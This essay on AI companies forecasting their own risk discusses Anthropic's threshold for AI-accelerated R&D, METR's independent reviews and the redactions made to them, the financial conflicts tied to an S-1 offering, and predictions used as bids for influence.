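Companies already make forecasts that trigger their own safety rules. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies if the company observes or expects that AI will double the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

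Acting on an expectation is reasonable here because a company that waits for test results will be late. The results show a faster trend only after the research behind it has happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a previous acceleration only afterwards.

But outsiders can't score this expectation. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company had also updated the threshold earlier in the year, so anyone tracking its judgements over time would have to check which definition each one used.

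That August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold in July. Zinner adds that METR considered the public version an understatement, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

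"Less than two" was probably true but misleading. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance somewhat. Readers would have learned much more from a stated 35% chance that the threshold had already been crossed.

METR had objected to Anthropic's conclusions before. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February 2026 concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The claim may still be right, but outside reviewers evidently find problems that a company's own process misses.

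### Forecaster, judge and funder

A company that forecasts its own risk, decides whether the forecast came true and pays for the work can favour itself at every stage, and no accuracy prize could offset the financial incentive to do so. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise at least $56 billion. A forecast that changed the offer price by 1% would change the proceeds by more than $500 million.

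Separating the roles fully is difficult because outsiders depend on the company for information. METR's three reviews of Anthropic this autumn show how much the terms of such reviews can vary. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed-up in AI R&D.

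| Review | METR's main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of model access | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | No redactions, minor wording changes |
| Acceleration, November | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

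Anthropic used the veto, its strongest formal power, less than its other powers. The review that drew on the most internal data lost the most evidence to redaction, probably because there was more to protect. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could speed up other developers, which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that redactions had affected the evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

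METR took no payment for the Mythos review, but evaluators also depend on companies for access, and one that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing it next time. A law guaranteeing access would remove that worry, and a levy on all large AI companies could pay for reviews without letting any company choose its reviewer.

AI companies should keep making forecasts, because their staff know the most about what is coming. A company could deposit its forecasts with an outside body, which would publish them a year later along with their scores. The company's plans would be out of date by then, and the forecasts couldn't change the outcome by alarming the public while they were sealed. But secrecy would also keep people from learning about a predicted danger, so the outside body should be free to tell a regulator about such a forecast straight away.

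### Predictions as bids for power

A more basic criticism is that many predictions aren't sincere attempts to describe the future. Harford retells a story from *Prophecy*, a 2026 book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. King Louis XI of France planned to execute his astrologer, who had correctly predicted a death at court. The king first asked the astrologer to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his own life by replying that he would die three days before the king.

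The astrologer's answer was a purely performative forecast. He gave it to change the king's decision, and the king could test it only by risking his own life. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can work similarly when a company argues that AI is so dangerous that only careful people, such as its own staff, should build it.

Harford adds that predictions can win attention and reputations. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that came true. Attention given to AI also leaves less for nuclear war or pandemics.

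The criticism is a good reason to distrust forecasts that nobody can score, but it doesn't show that a forecast is false, because a person can want influence and still be right. Nor does it show that AI companies always exaggerate the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot in its prospectus to sound like a normal business. The August report erred in the same direction. A company might well stress danger to regulators and reassure potential investors, so it would be worth asking for its probability on the same question in both settings.

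Scoring would have stopped Babson from advertising only his successes. It does less to limit the influence of whoever chooses the questions, since a programme that asks only about catastrophe draws attention to catastrophe regardless of how accurate its forecasts are. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops. Such omissions would be less likely if critics of the AI companies and critics of the forecasters both wrote some of the questions.
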